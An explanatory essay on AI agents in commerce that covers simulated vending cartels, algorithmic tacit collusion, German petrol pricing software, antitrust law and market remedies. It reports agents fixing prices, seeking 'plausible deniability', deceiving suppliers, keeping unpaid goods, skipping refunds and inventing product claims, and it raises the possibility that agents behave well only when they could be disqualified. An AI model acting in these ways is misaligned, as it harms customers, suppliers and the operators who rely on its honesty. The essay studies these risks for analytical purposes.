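Customers can lose out on refunds as well as prices. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 paid just $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games. When Soltes and Jung charged agents for computing, some stopped reviewing refund requests because thinking about them cost money.

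### A game or a business?

The agents knew they were in a simulation, so their behavior there doesn't necessarily show how they would act in a real market. Some of their reasoning supports this objection. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Sol asked for Opus to be disqualified, a request that fits a game better than a business.

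The same doubt applies to good behaviour. In an example from Li and colleagues' guide to classifying emails, an agent refuses to fix prices because it does not want to risk "getting disqualified". An agent that refuses for this reason might accept where nobody can disqualify it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models, but we can't tell from this whether it would also join fewer in a real shop.

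Other passages fit the objection less well. Fable called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same game considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It wouldn't need deniability if it thought nothing was at stake, although it may just have been imitating the way people write about such schemes. Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing could break American competition law and later proposed price floors anyway. According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson believes that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but that nobody has yet shown that current models do.

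It is also unclear how much the profit goal matters, since nobody appears to have published Arena games with a rule against price agreements. Fable might have obeyed a clear rule, because at one point it was unsure whether coordination "would violate competition rules". In Tang and colleagues' market, one sentence about accuracy fixed Gemini's listings. But the profit goal can't be the only cause, because GPT-5.5 had the same goal as Fable and turned down every cartel.

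Encouragingly, none of the four newest games produced a cartel, whereas all six earlier games did. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1 time in 200, but all three models had changed, so we can't say which model was responsible. Four games are also too few to rule out that these models collude in as many as half of their games.

The new models still deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms already agreed on, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. It won three of the four games, with an average final balance of $10,530, compared with about $8,000 for each of the other two.

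## Can pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement?

The vending agents on Bay Street arranged their prices by email, so the emails showed who had proposed what. Tacit collusion leaves no such record, because each seller sees only its rivals' prices. Each keeps its own price high because it expects that a price cut would lose it more money later than it would gain now.

### Why a seller might not undercut

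Suppose that two sellers, X and Y, offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. In every period, 100 customers each buy one product or nothing. Some prefer X's product and others Y's, so the cheaper seller gets most of the customers but not all of them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used a market like this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the best-known experiment on the subject, and many later researchers have adopted it. With their settings, scaled to 100 customers, the profits per period are:

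| | X's price | Y's price | X's profit | Y's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| Both charge the joint-profit price | $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| X undercuts | $1.66 | $1.92 | $41.17 | $20.07 |

The competitive price is $1.47, where neither seller can gain by changing only its own price. A single owner of both products would charge $1.92.

If the sellers met only once, X would cut its price to $1.66 and earn an extra $7.42. But suppose that they meet every period, and that each charges $1.92 until the other cuts its price, then $1.47 forever. X can earn $33.75 in every period, or $41.17 once and $22.29 from then on. If δ is again the weight on the next period's profit, keeping the high price is worthwhile when

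δ ≥ (41.17 − 33.75) / (41.17 − 22.29) ≈ 0.39

A seller that reprices every day values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so it passes this test easily. It would also pass with a much milder punishment. One period at the competitive price costs X $11.46, enough to deter a price cut if δ is at least 0.65. The algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) learned to punish a price cut for one period and then cooperate again.

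Sellers are therefore usually patient enough to keep prices high, but they also have to settle on a price without discussing it and interpret each other's price changes. When X cuts its price, Y cannot tell whether X has cheated, is clearing old stock, or is trying out a new price. Pricing software helps with part of this problem by responding within minutes, which leaves a cheater little time to profit.

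### Fewer orders at a higher price

Restaurant D's agent won an order by selling a $15 dinner for $12, at its owner's expense. Colluding sellers instead give up orders to earn more from each one. In the example, when the price rises from $1.47 to $1.92, each seller's orders fall from 47 to 36 per period, but its profit rises by half. A firm that judged its pricing agent by orders won would think the agent was doing badly.

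Consumer welfare falls by about $39 per period, from $71.50 to $32.70, while the sellers' combined profit rises by only $23. The other $16 is lost because 21 customers who would have bought at the competitive price now buy nothing, even though most of them value the product at more than it costs to make.

### Algorithms that learned to punish

Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether simple algorithms would discover this strategy on their own. They used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it could charge. Each cell holds an estimate, called Q, of the total future profit from charging that price in that situation, with later profits discounted by δ. After every period, the algorithm updates one cell:

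Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price the algorithm charged, π is the profit it earned, and s′ is the situation that followed. The last term is the highest estimate in the row for s′. The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate. For example, if α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is $600, the profit is $33.75, and the highest estimate in the row for s′ is $620, the new estimate is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (33.75 + 0.95 × 620), or about $603.

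Each situation is the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period. This gives the algorithm just enough memory to punish a price cut, since it can learn to charge less after its rival cut its price than after its rival held steady. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations, and the table has 3,375 cells, one for each price in each situation. At first the algorithm chooses prices at random so that it tries everything, and over time it relies more and more on its table.

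To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Profit gain places the average profit per seller, π, on a scale where 0% is the profit under competition, π_N, and 100% is the profit under perfect collusion, π_M. Under perfect collusion, sellers charge the price that maximizes their joint profit. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, the average profit gain was always between 70% and 90%. It was 85% in the combination studied most closely, equivalent to about $32 per seller in the example.

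High prices alone do not prove collusion, so the researchers tested what kept them high. They took pairs of trained algorithms and forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. Its rival then cut its price too, and both gradually raised their prices, usually returning to the old level within five to seven periods. In pairs where both had been charging $1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to roughly $1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the discounted profit of the algorithm that made it by 3% to 4% on average.

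After a small forced price cut, both algorithms lowered their prices even further in the next period, which looks like punishment. If prices had just been drifting back to their usual level, they would have risen straight away.

The algorithms also competed when theory predicts they should. When δ was reduced to 0.35, below the threshold of about 0.39, the profit gain fell to 16%. Up to 12 percentage points of that could arise because the 15 available prices did not include the exact competitive price. Algorithms with no memory of past prices also earned only slightly more than the competitive profit.

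Collusion weakened with more sellers but did not disappear. The profit gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, whereas early laboratory studies with people rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never among four. Even when customers regarded the products as identical and bought the cheapest, the gain was above 77%, so a buyer agent that compares every offer will still pay more than the competitive price if all the sellers charge more.

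### Two prompts for a language model

In the main experiment of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods, each for one of two competing sellers. They chose GPT-4 because it did best at pricing in a market with no rival. Each agent saw its cost, an upper limit on sensible prices, and up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It also wrote down plans and insights for itself to use in the next period. The agents could not exchange messages, and nobody told them how customers would respond to prices or that the rival was a machine.

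The instructions asked each agent to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". Fish and colleagues then added one of two endings:

- The profit prompt told the agent to explore many pricing strategies, but said "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The undercutting prompt encouraged risky or aggressive experiments, and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It told the agent to settle on a strategy only once it was confident that no other would earn more.

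They ran each version 21 times and averaged the last 50 periods. Both versions produced prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the profit prompt. In February 2026, they repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2.

| Model and prompt | Average price | Average profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit prompt | Highest, sometimes above $1.92 | Close to $33.75 | Close to 100% |
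| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | $1.69 | $28.62 | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | $1.79 | $27.19 | 43% |

The prompts' effect is worrying because neither mentions collusion, and a shopkeeper could write either one innocently. The undercutting prompt stated that lower prices bring more sales, but agents given the profit prompt also said this when asked, so the statement does not explain the gap.

Fish and colleagues present the GPT-5.2 result as evidence that the problem has persisted. It has persisted, but GPT-5.2 also earned much less than GPT-4 did under the same prompt. Two sellers that both kept their price at $1.79 would earn about $32.50 each. GPT-5.2's average profit was $27.19, so in some runs prices must have been much lower or higher than $1.79, or one seller must have undercut the other. The median profit, $29.19, corresponds to a gain of 60%.

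### Fear of a price war

The agents may have kept prices high to avoid a price war. Of the 88,419 sentences in their written plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of these were about avoiding one. About 60% came from agents with the profit prompt.

A model's stated reasons may not affect its choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether they do. They returned to an early point in a finished run, erased the agent's notes, and replaced its plan with a sentence such as "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices to protect profit margins". They compared the agent's next price with the one it had originally chosen. Across 3,024 trials, the new price was an average of 3.9 cents higher. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered the price by 3.8 cents. Erasing the notes cannot explain both results, because the researchers erased them in both tests and prices moved in opposite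 directions.

Worrying about a price war raises prices, but only by 3.9 cents, a small part of the 45-cent gap between the competitive and joint-profit prices. The effect was larger for agents with the undercutting prompt, at 5.8 cents compared with 2.0. Fish and colleagues suggest that the profit prompt already made agents cautious, even when their notes did not mention it.

Telling agents to care less about the future did not lower prices, although in theory an impatient seller should undercut more. When Fish and colleagues added to the undercutting prompt that early profit is better than late profit, the average price stayed at $1.69, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

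The evidence that agents actually punish price cuts is weaker. With the profit prompt, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent cut its own by about one cent in the next period, and this response faded over several periods. With the undercutting prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. But in the two-seller example, a seller that dropped its price from $1.92 to $1.66 for one period would gain $7.42 and then lose only about $2.60 from such a mild response. These are average responses, and the agents may have reacted more strongly to large cuts. Still, they seem to have expected a price war that their rivals would not have started.

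When one seller had the more cautious profit prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt, both charged more than the competitive price, but the undercutting seller charged less than its rival and earned more. This also suggests that the seller with the profit prompt did not punish price cuts effectively, since effective punishment would have kept its rival from profiting from them.

### Other models and markets

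Fish and colleagues found similar results when demand varied at random, when one seller had a better product, and in first-price auctions, where two bidders compete for an item and the winner pays its own bid. The agents in these auctions are buyers, so collusion hurts the seller. In a follow-up study, they found that Claude and Gemini models also set high prices, to varying degrees. Neves and Bussmann, in a separate simulation published by Stanford Computational Antitrust, also found that pairs of language models kept prices above the competitive level without being told to.

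Agents can divide a market instead of raising a price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which companies run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce. Without exchanging messages, the companies came to specialize in different goods, so each faced little competition in the goods it sold. The same paper cites work by Affonso on what he calls vertical tacit collusion, in which a platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. For example, a platform might learn which position on the page sells best while a seller learns how much more it can charge there, and together these strategies raise the price the buyer pays.

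Most of these experiments involve two identical sellers, the easiest case for collusion. Real markets usually have more than two sellers and several kinds of software, so these results probably overstate the risk. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets where sellers run on different language models, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines which differences between agents, such as how patient they are, disrupt collusion.

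### Collusion or bad learning?

Critics of the Q-learning experiments object first to the long training time. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its prices every five minutes would need eight years, and would lose money on random prices for much of that time. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the algorithms settle, and that firms can train software in simulations before using it.

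Simulated training transfers poorly, however. When the researchers paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not to its old level. This problem largely doesn't apply to language models, which reach high prices without any special training within 300 periods, or less than a year for a shop that reprices daily.

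Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2023) that the results also depend on how the algorithm learns. An algorithm that learns only from the price it charged can keep prices far above the competitive level. If it also calculates what its other prices would have earned against the rival's current price, it quickly learns that undercutting is more profitable, and prices fall towards the competitive level. Even giving an algorithm the information that customers buy less at higher prices can make a large difference.

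Other design choices also affect whether pricing algorithms collude. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), Q-learning algorithms that keep experimenting enough do not collude, and there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes a test in which an advanced algorithm exploited a slower one instead of colluding with it. These findings do not rule out algorithmic collusion, but they make it unsafe to predict what a firm's software will do from experiments with a different design.

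The most serious objection is that the high prices may be a mistake. Suppose both algorithms try a low price at the same time. Each records a low profit, but neither has data on what it would have earned by cutting alone. Both then keep their prices high, without any threat of punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) discusses this type of mechanism, which Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. It also reports that a rival's price cut followed by a return to high prices can occur without any real scheme of rewards and punishments, so forcing a price cut and observing the response is not a conclusive test for such a scheme. A complete test would check every possible departure from the strategy. Researchers have done this for markets with two possible prices, but with 15 there are far too many strategies to check.

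In Calvano and colleagues' main setting, both algorithms played the most profitable response to each other in about half of the sessions, and on average they missed only 0.2% of the profit available. But they did much worse in situations that rarely arose, and almost never had a strategy that was optimal everywhere. A newer algorithm provides some support for the punishment explanation. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a method that can choose any price rather than one from a fixed list, and found that successful runs relied on rewards and punishments.

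How long a high price lasts depends on whether it results from a mistake or from sellers punishing price cuts, though customers pay $1.92 either way. A high price that results from a mistake disappears once a competitor installs better software and finds that undercutting is profitable. If sellers punish price cuts effectively, undercutting is unprofitable even with better software, so the high price can survive. GPT-4's high prices therefore seem less likely to last than those of the Q-learning algorithms, because its rival could profit from undercutting it.

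### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is scarce because firms seldom reveal what pricing software they use, and language models have only recently begun to set prices. Pricing software in general is common, though. In 2015, more than a third of the sellers of about 1,600 bestselling products on Amazon were using it. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as early users of generative AI for pricing.

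The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examined German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The data are unusually detailed because stations have to report every price change. The study compared stations' margins (retail price minus wholesale cost) before and after the stations adopted the software.

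A 2020 working paper reports that after gas stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by an average of 9% at stations with local competitors and did not rise at stations without any. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which would be consistent with the algorithms needing time to learn.

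The results suggest that the software changed how the stations competed. If it were simply better at pricing, stations with no competitors should also have gained from it, as should stations that adopted it when their competitors did not.

However, Assad and colleagues could not see which stations used the software. They inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals, so they may have misclassified some stations. Stations also chose when to adopt the software. A station that expected its margins to rise might have been more likely to adopt, so the software could appear to have caused a rise that would have happened anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption by other stations of the same brand to predict whether a station would adopt. This works only if the brand's decision affected local margins through the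 software alone, but a brand could have changed its pricing policy at the same time.

The study also cannot show what the software had learned. Both stations may have used the same supplier, or the algorithms may have raised prices without punishing anyone. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites research by Brown and MacKay showing that prices can rise for all sellers just because some have faster pricing technology than others. A slow seller has little reason to cut its price if a fast rival will match the cut within the hour. Collusion is also easier in petrol markets, where the product is nearly identical and prices are public, so the 28% may not apply to restaurants or clothes.

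### What competition law can reach

American and European law generally prohibit price-fixing only when competitors have coordinated. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even without a formal agreement. Setting a price in response to a rival's public price is legal under both.

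Tacit collusion is hard to prohibit in practice. The owner of a petrol station can see the price across the street, and a court can hardly order her to ignore it or tell her what she should have charged. Calvano and colleagues add that authorities have been lenient because they considered tacit collusion very difficult for people to achieve. If software achieves it more easily, that leniency does more harm.

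Authorities have had the most success when people made the agreement and used software to carry it out. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing and AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* describes a 2016 British case in which two sellers of celebrity posters on Amazon agreed not to undercut each other and programmed their software accordingly. When the software malfunctioned, they complained to each other by email, which gave the authorities written evidence.

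Most current American cases concern competitors that use the same pricing software. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026) reports that on 29 July 2026 a federal appeals court let guests of Atlantic City casino hotels proceed with a lawsuit against the hotels and their software supplier, Cendyn. The guests allege that the hotels gave the software confidential prices and occupancy figures and followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. The court found only that the guests had made a plausible case, not that the hotels had broken the law.

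A different appeals court had rejected *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a similar lawsuit about Las Vegas hotels, in 2025. The plaintiffs in that case did not claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* reports that courts have generally been more receptive to such lawsuits when competitors pool confidential data than when the software uses public information or a company's own records.

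The Department of Justice takes a similar position. In November 2025, it reached a settlement that restricts how RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, can use recent, detailed data. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and that a court allowed a group of states to pursue their own claims against RealPage and three landlords. So far, the department has brought civil cases over pricing software. But according to Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026), Daniel Glad, the acting head of its criminal antitrust enforcement, has warned that companies could face prosecution if they share confidential data with the understanding that the software will use it to set competitors' prices.

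Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices* reports that the European Commission has made pricing algorithms an enforcement priority. It also reports that the British competition authority has warned that algorithms make tacit coordination easier when they react predictably to rivals, though this warning does not make such algorithms illegal.

These cases don't clearly cover Fish and colleagues' experiment. Two merchants could each ask a language model to maximize long-run profit, give it only public prices and their own sales, and end up charging $1.79 instead of $1.47. Neither would have agreed to anything or shared confidential information. A cautious merchant might even ask the model whether it would collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT this in October 2024, it said it would not. Glad has said that "'The model did it' is not compliance", but a prosecutor would still need evidence of an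 agreement.

The broadest new statute is California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Enforcers' Intensifying Focus On Algorithmic Pricing Tools*, it defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. Two shops that give the same language model each other's public prices might well be using one. But the law prohibits only using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade and coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. If the two shops never communicated and nobody pressured them, they probably would not have broken the law.

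## Which market rules and agent designs reduce the problem?

Competition law does not address most bad deals, so remedies have to come from the markets themselves. These can target a seller's claims, how the buyer agent chooses, the payment, or what happens after the sale, but sellers can get around each of them.

### Letting good sellers prove their quality

A claim that any seller can make for free soon carries no information, but a claim that the seller can prove can still inform buyers. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) show that when sellers can reveal their quality at no cost or stay silent, but cannot lie, even those with bad news end up revealing it.

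Suppose three restaurants serve dinners worth $40, $30 and $10 to buyers. Each restaurant knows its own quality, and buyers pay whatever they expect a dinner to be worth. If all three stay silent, buyers pay the average, $26.67. The best restaurant gains $13.33 by publishing proof of its quality. Buyers then know that a silent restaurant is one of the other two, worth $20 on average, so the $30 restaurant publishes too. The last restaurant can stay silent, but buyers can now infer that its dinner is worth $10.

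Voluntary disclosure works only if proof is cheap and buyer agents treat missing proof as a bad sign. If proof costs $12, the $40 restaurant still publishes, but the $30 restaurant doesn't, because it would gain only $10. A buyer agent that ignores a missing allergen certificate will keep paying the worst restaurant the price of an average dinner.

A platform can also measure performance itself and publish the results. Tang and colleagues needed only 300 test runs to learn what ten Amazon data tools could do. A store that tested each tool on what its listing promised would have caught the contact database falsely listed as a product scraper. Sellers could cheat by recognizing the tests and performing well only then, so the store should disguise its tests as ordinary orders and repeat them. Testing is more practical for software than for dinners, which somebody has to buy and analyse.

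However, publishing everything can backfire. In the markets simulated in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), too little information prevented worthwhile trades, but more detail could make agents compete harder over how to split the gains. Publishing a seller's quality is therefore safer than publishing a buyer's reservation price.

### Warnings and plainer listings

In *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), a "Sponsored" label on a listing countered sales language better than a warning to the buyer agent did. The paper tested five models that chose between two software tools, one of them described in sales language. The label lowered that tool's share of choices by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models. A warning that some tools were commercial partners made Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose the promoted tool 12 points less often, but the other four models changed by three points or less.

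These tests were exploratory. The warning mentioned commercial partners but did not tell the agent to disregard praise, so a more direct warning might work better.

Wang had more success changing the listings. In a preregistered experiment, the praised tool could not do the job. For example, it could email only three people when the user needed to reach 120. GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool 49% of the time when the listings were in prose. This rose to 75% when the listings showed limits in separate fields, and to 88% when Wang also removed the praise. When Wang removed the praise but kept the prose, the model picked the capable tool 84% of the time, so it could compare the numbers but the praise distracted it. With GPT-5.4-mini, removing the praise helped but the fields alone did not.

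Sellers can lie in fields as well as in prose, and Wang did not test any way of verifying the fields. But a field is easier to check than a sentence, and a platform can fill it in from its own measurements.

### Waiting before choosing

First-proposal bias rewards sellers for speed, and financial exchanges have had a similar problem. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, explains that most exchanges handle orders one at a time, so a trader who is a millionth of a second faster can take the whole profit. The researchers studied two investments that track the S&P 500 share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved, the other was briefly out of date, and the first trader to react made money. The median opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011 but remained about as profitable. One company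 spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round-trip time for data between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13.

Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treats them all as simultaneous, and fills them at the single price where supply meets demand. With an interval of that length, a trader who is one millisecond faster benefits only if news arrives in the last millisecond, which happens about 1% of the time.

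A buyer agent could similarly wait 30 seconds before looking at any offers. Restaurant C would still reply first with its $30 dinner, but the agent would also see A's $22 dinner, so C would have to compete on price. C could try to get around the wait with an offer that expires after ten seconds, so the platform would have to ban such offers.

An exchange can match identical shares on price alone, but a buyer agent has to compare different dinners. The agent may also favour a particular place in the list, so Wang recommends randomizing the order. Shuffling treats sellers equally by stopping them from profiting from a fixed position, but it does not improve the agent's judgment and can leave the customer worse off. If the agent always takes the first offer and C is always first, the customer gains $10. If the platform shuffles A, B and C, she is equally likely to gain $18, lose $20 or gain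 $10, for an average gain of less than $3.

Shuffling also cannot restore information that the listings have lost. Tang and colleagues shuffled the tools for every question, but buyers choosing from Gemini's listings still did little better than chance.

### Limits and signatures at the point of payment

A spending limit enforced by the payment system holds even if a seller persuades the agent to ignore it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in 2025, uses signed digital records called mandates. An intent mandate records what the user has authorized the agent to buy, and a cart mandate records the items and price. Software can compare the two and reject a $45 dinner if the limit is $40.

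But C's $30 dinner would pass this check, and so would B's, because B claims in its listing that the dinner is gluten-free. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, notes that such records don't prove what a purchase is worth to the buyer or that its price is fair. The records could still help in a dispute. If B had signed a cart that included the words "gluten-free", the customer could show what B had promised.

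Marketplaces can check other actions too. In the simulated market of *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), agents can only propose actions, which take effect after a platform validates them. A similar check could have stopped D's agent from selling a $15 dinner for $12, if D had entered the dinner's cost.

*BazaarBench* describes a mistake that such checks could prevent. A seller agent running on GPT-5.4-mini already had buyers for a listing when it made counteroffers to three more buyers and scheduled a third meeting. The agent could see its earlier commitments, but no field marked the item as promised. A marketplace that reserves an item as soon as its seller accepts an offer would prevent double selling, whichever model the seller uses.

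### Proving how a seller set its price

Xie's paper is mainly about proof that sellers provide. An attested offer includes technical evidence of how the seller's agent set its price. The evidence can cover the agent's estimate of what the product is worth to the buyer, or show that the agent followed a pricing rule its principal had promised to keep. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments with agents.

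Suppose a buyer and a seller have agreed that the price of a dinner should leave the buyer 20% of its value to her. The seller's agent thinks the dinner is worth $40 to her and asks for $32. Her own agent thinks it is worth $35 and will pay at most $28, so they make no deal even though both agents followed the rule. Proof that the seller's agent followed the rule would not help. Proof of the information behind the $40 estimate might persuade the buyer's agent to pay more. That could allow a deal, but it could also help the seller justify a higher price.

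In one of Xie's numerical examples, when the seller proves that its pricing is restrained, the buyer can relax a strict limit, and the seller's payoff rises by 29% before the cost of the proof. But sellers may provide too little of this proof, because buyers get part of the benefit, and too much proof that justifies high prices. The proof also covers only the information the seller supplies, so an agent can follow its promised rule perfectly while using false information about the dinner.

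### Making sure both sides deliver

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market where agents could take the other side's goods and send nothing back. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 bartered three kinds of goods for 200 rounds. Partway through, the researchers began adding programs that always cheated, eventually reaching 16. They ran the market once under each of eight sets of rules and summed the honest agents' average utility across the rounds.

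| Rule | Total utility |
|---|---|
| Neutral mediator carries out the trade | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners and find new ones | 1,352 |
| Regulator fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts with penalties | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Paid complaints to an adjudicator | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish one another | 685 |

If both sides hand a trade to the mediator, neither can cheat, and the service is free. Contracts did worse than messages alone because they were slow and agents often refused to sign them. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with messages alone.

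The smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance. When Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language models told to sabotage the mediated market, the strongest of six attacks reduced honest agents' utility by 13.3%, but the first attack raised it by 14%. They think the saboteurs accidentally provided useful trades, but with one run per attack, the increase could also be due to chance.

The mediator guarantees delivery but doesn't check quality. It could give the customer B's dinner and give B her $20, exactly as agreed, even if the dinner were inedible.

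### Penalties based on complaints

Deposits reduced deceptive sales in Lei and colleagues' market, but they work only if buyers can prove that a claim was false. Platforms often have only complaints as evidence, and some complaints are mistaken. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty that uses complaints alone and tested it in simulated markets.

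The study's merchant agents sold products from real catalogues and ran on four models, none newer than 2025. Each agent saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. The researchers counted an added attribute as invented if the full product record did not support it. Under pressure to win or to match a rival, the agents had invention rates of 63% to 80%, despite instructions to be honest. Of the six wordings tried for the honesty instruction, only a warning about the reputation penalty made a substantial difference, and only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

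Differences in setup may explain why this result seems inconsistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that one sentence about accuracy fixed Gemini's listings. Yang and colleagues used older models and put them under explicit competitive pressure. Their merchants also sold nearly identical products, so they had few true advantages to mention.

Lying also helped sellers, because buyer models that saw an honest listing next to one with invented features chose the false one at least 80% of the time.

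The penalty reduces a seller's rating, which costs it sales:

penalty = c × (1 + λ × r) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the share of customers who complain, and τ is the share the platform forgives. The seller's rating, r, runs from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity of the penalty. In the main simulation, satisfied customers complain by mistake 5% of the time and τ is 7.5%, so honest sellers normally lose nothing. The constant λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers, because customers are less likely to question what a trusted seller says.

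The platform never needs to know which claims are true. In this example, c is 1, and the two dishonest sellers each mislead a fifth of their customers:

| | Honest seller | Dishonest, 2.5 stars | Dishonest, 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled customers who complain | – | 33% | 20% |
| Share of all customers who complain | 5% | 10.6% | 8% |
| Share above the forgiven 7.5% | 0 | 3.1 points | 0.5 points |
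| Multiplier for rating | – | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Stars lost | 0 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

The multiplier is meant to offset customers' trust in highly rated sellers, but in this example it falls short. The forgiven 7.5% covers nearly all the complaints about the five-star seller, so that seller loses much less than its lower-rated rival.

Across thirty versions of a market with 30 merchants, the penalty produced the best combined result for customers and honest sellers with all four models. Honest sellers kept all their sales with it, compared with 89% to 96% under five other penalties.

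But the penalty alone barely changed what merchants wrote. They became more honest only when the researchers also gave each merchant agent a note, after its rating fell, with an instruction to reconsider why it might have lost reputation and sales. When the agents kept this note in memory, invention fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the two commercial ones. A neutral note given at the same points had almost no effect. A platform cannot force sellers to install such a note, but sellers who lose orders because of a poor rating have a reason to do so.

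Sellers can also lie just enough to stay below the penalty threshold. If 30% of misled customers complain, a seller can mislead 10% of its customers without penalty. When Yang and colleagues told agents to do this, the agents lied far too much and lost their ratings, but better models might calculate more accurately.

The method also needs enough honest sellers, because the platform estimates the normal rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints. That requirement is worrying because these merchants often invented attributes. The simulation left out rivals who file false complaints. Such rivals could push an honest seller to the threshold by raising its complaint rate by only 2.5 points.

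### Sellers that return under a new name

A bad rating has little effect on a seller that can open a new account. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market where one cheat controlled up to nine of the 12 seller accounts and advertised poor cars as better ones. When an account's rating fell below 0.3 out of 1, the cheat replaced that account with a new one that started at 0.8.

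The buyer agents avoided most of the bad cars. The cheating seller earned less than 5% of all revenue with three fraudulent accounts and 10% to 17% with nine, depending on the buyers' model. But buyers also bid more cautiously, making about six bids per round instead of ten, so honest sellers probably lost business too.

Karten and colleagues then told buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating. With six fraudulent accounts and Gemini 3 Flash as the buyer, this cut the cheat's share of revenue by about 30%. They also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to spot the fraud, but its detection rate rose only from 88% to 92%. A simpler remedy, which they didn't test, might be to start new accounts with a lower rating or require a deposit, though either would make it harder for honest newcomers to compete.

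### Stopping agents from selling at a loss

In the second market in Agent Bazaar, the problem was prices that were too low, the opposite of price-fixing. Five firms sold the same product, which cost $1 a unit, and customers bought from the cheapest of the firms they saw. When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 and none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

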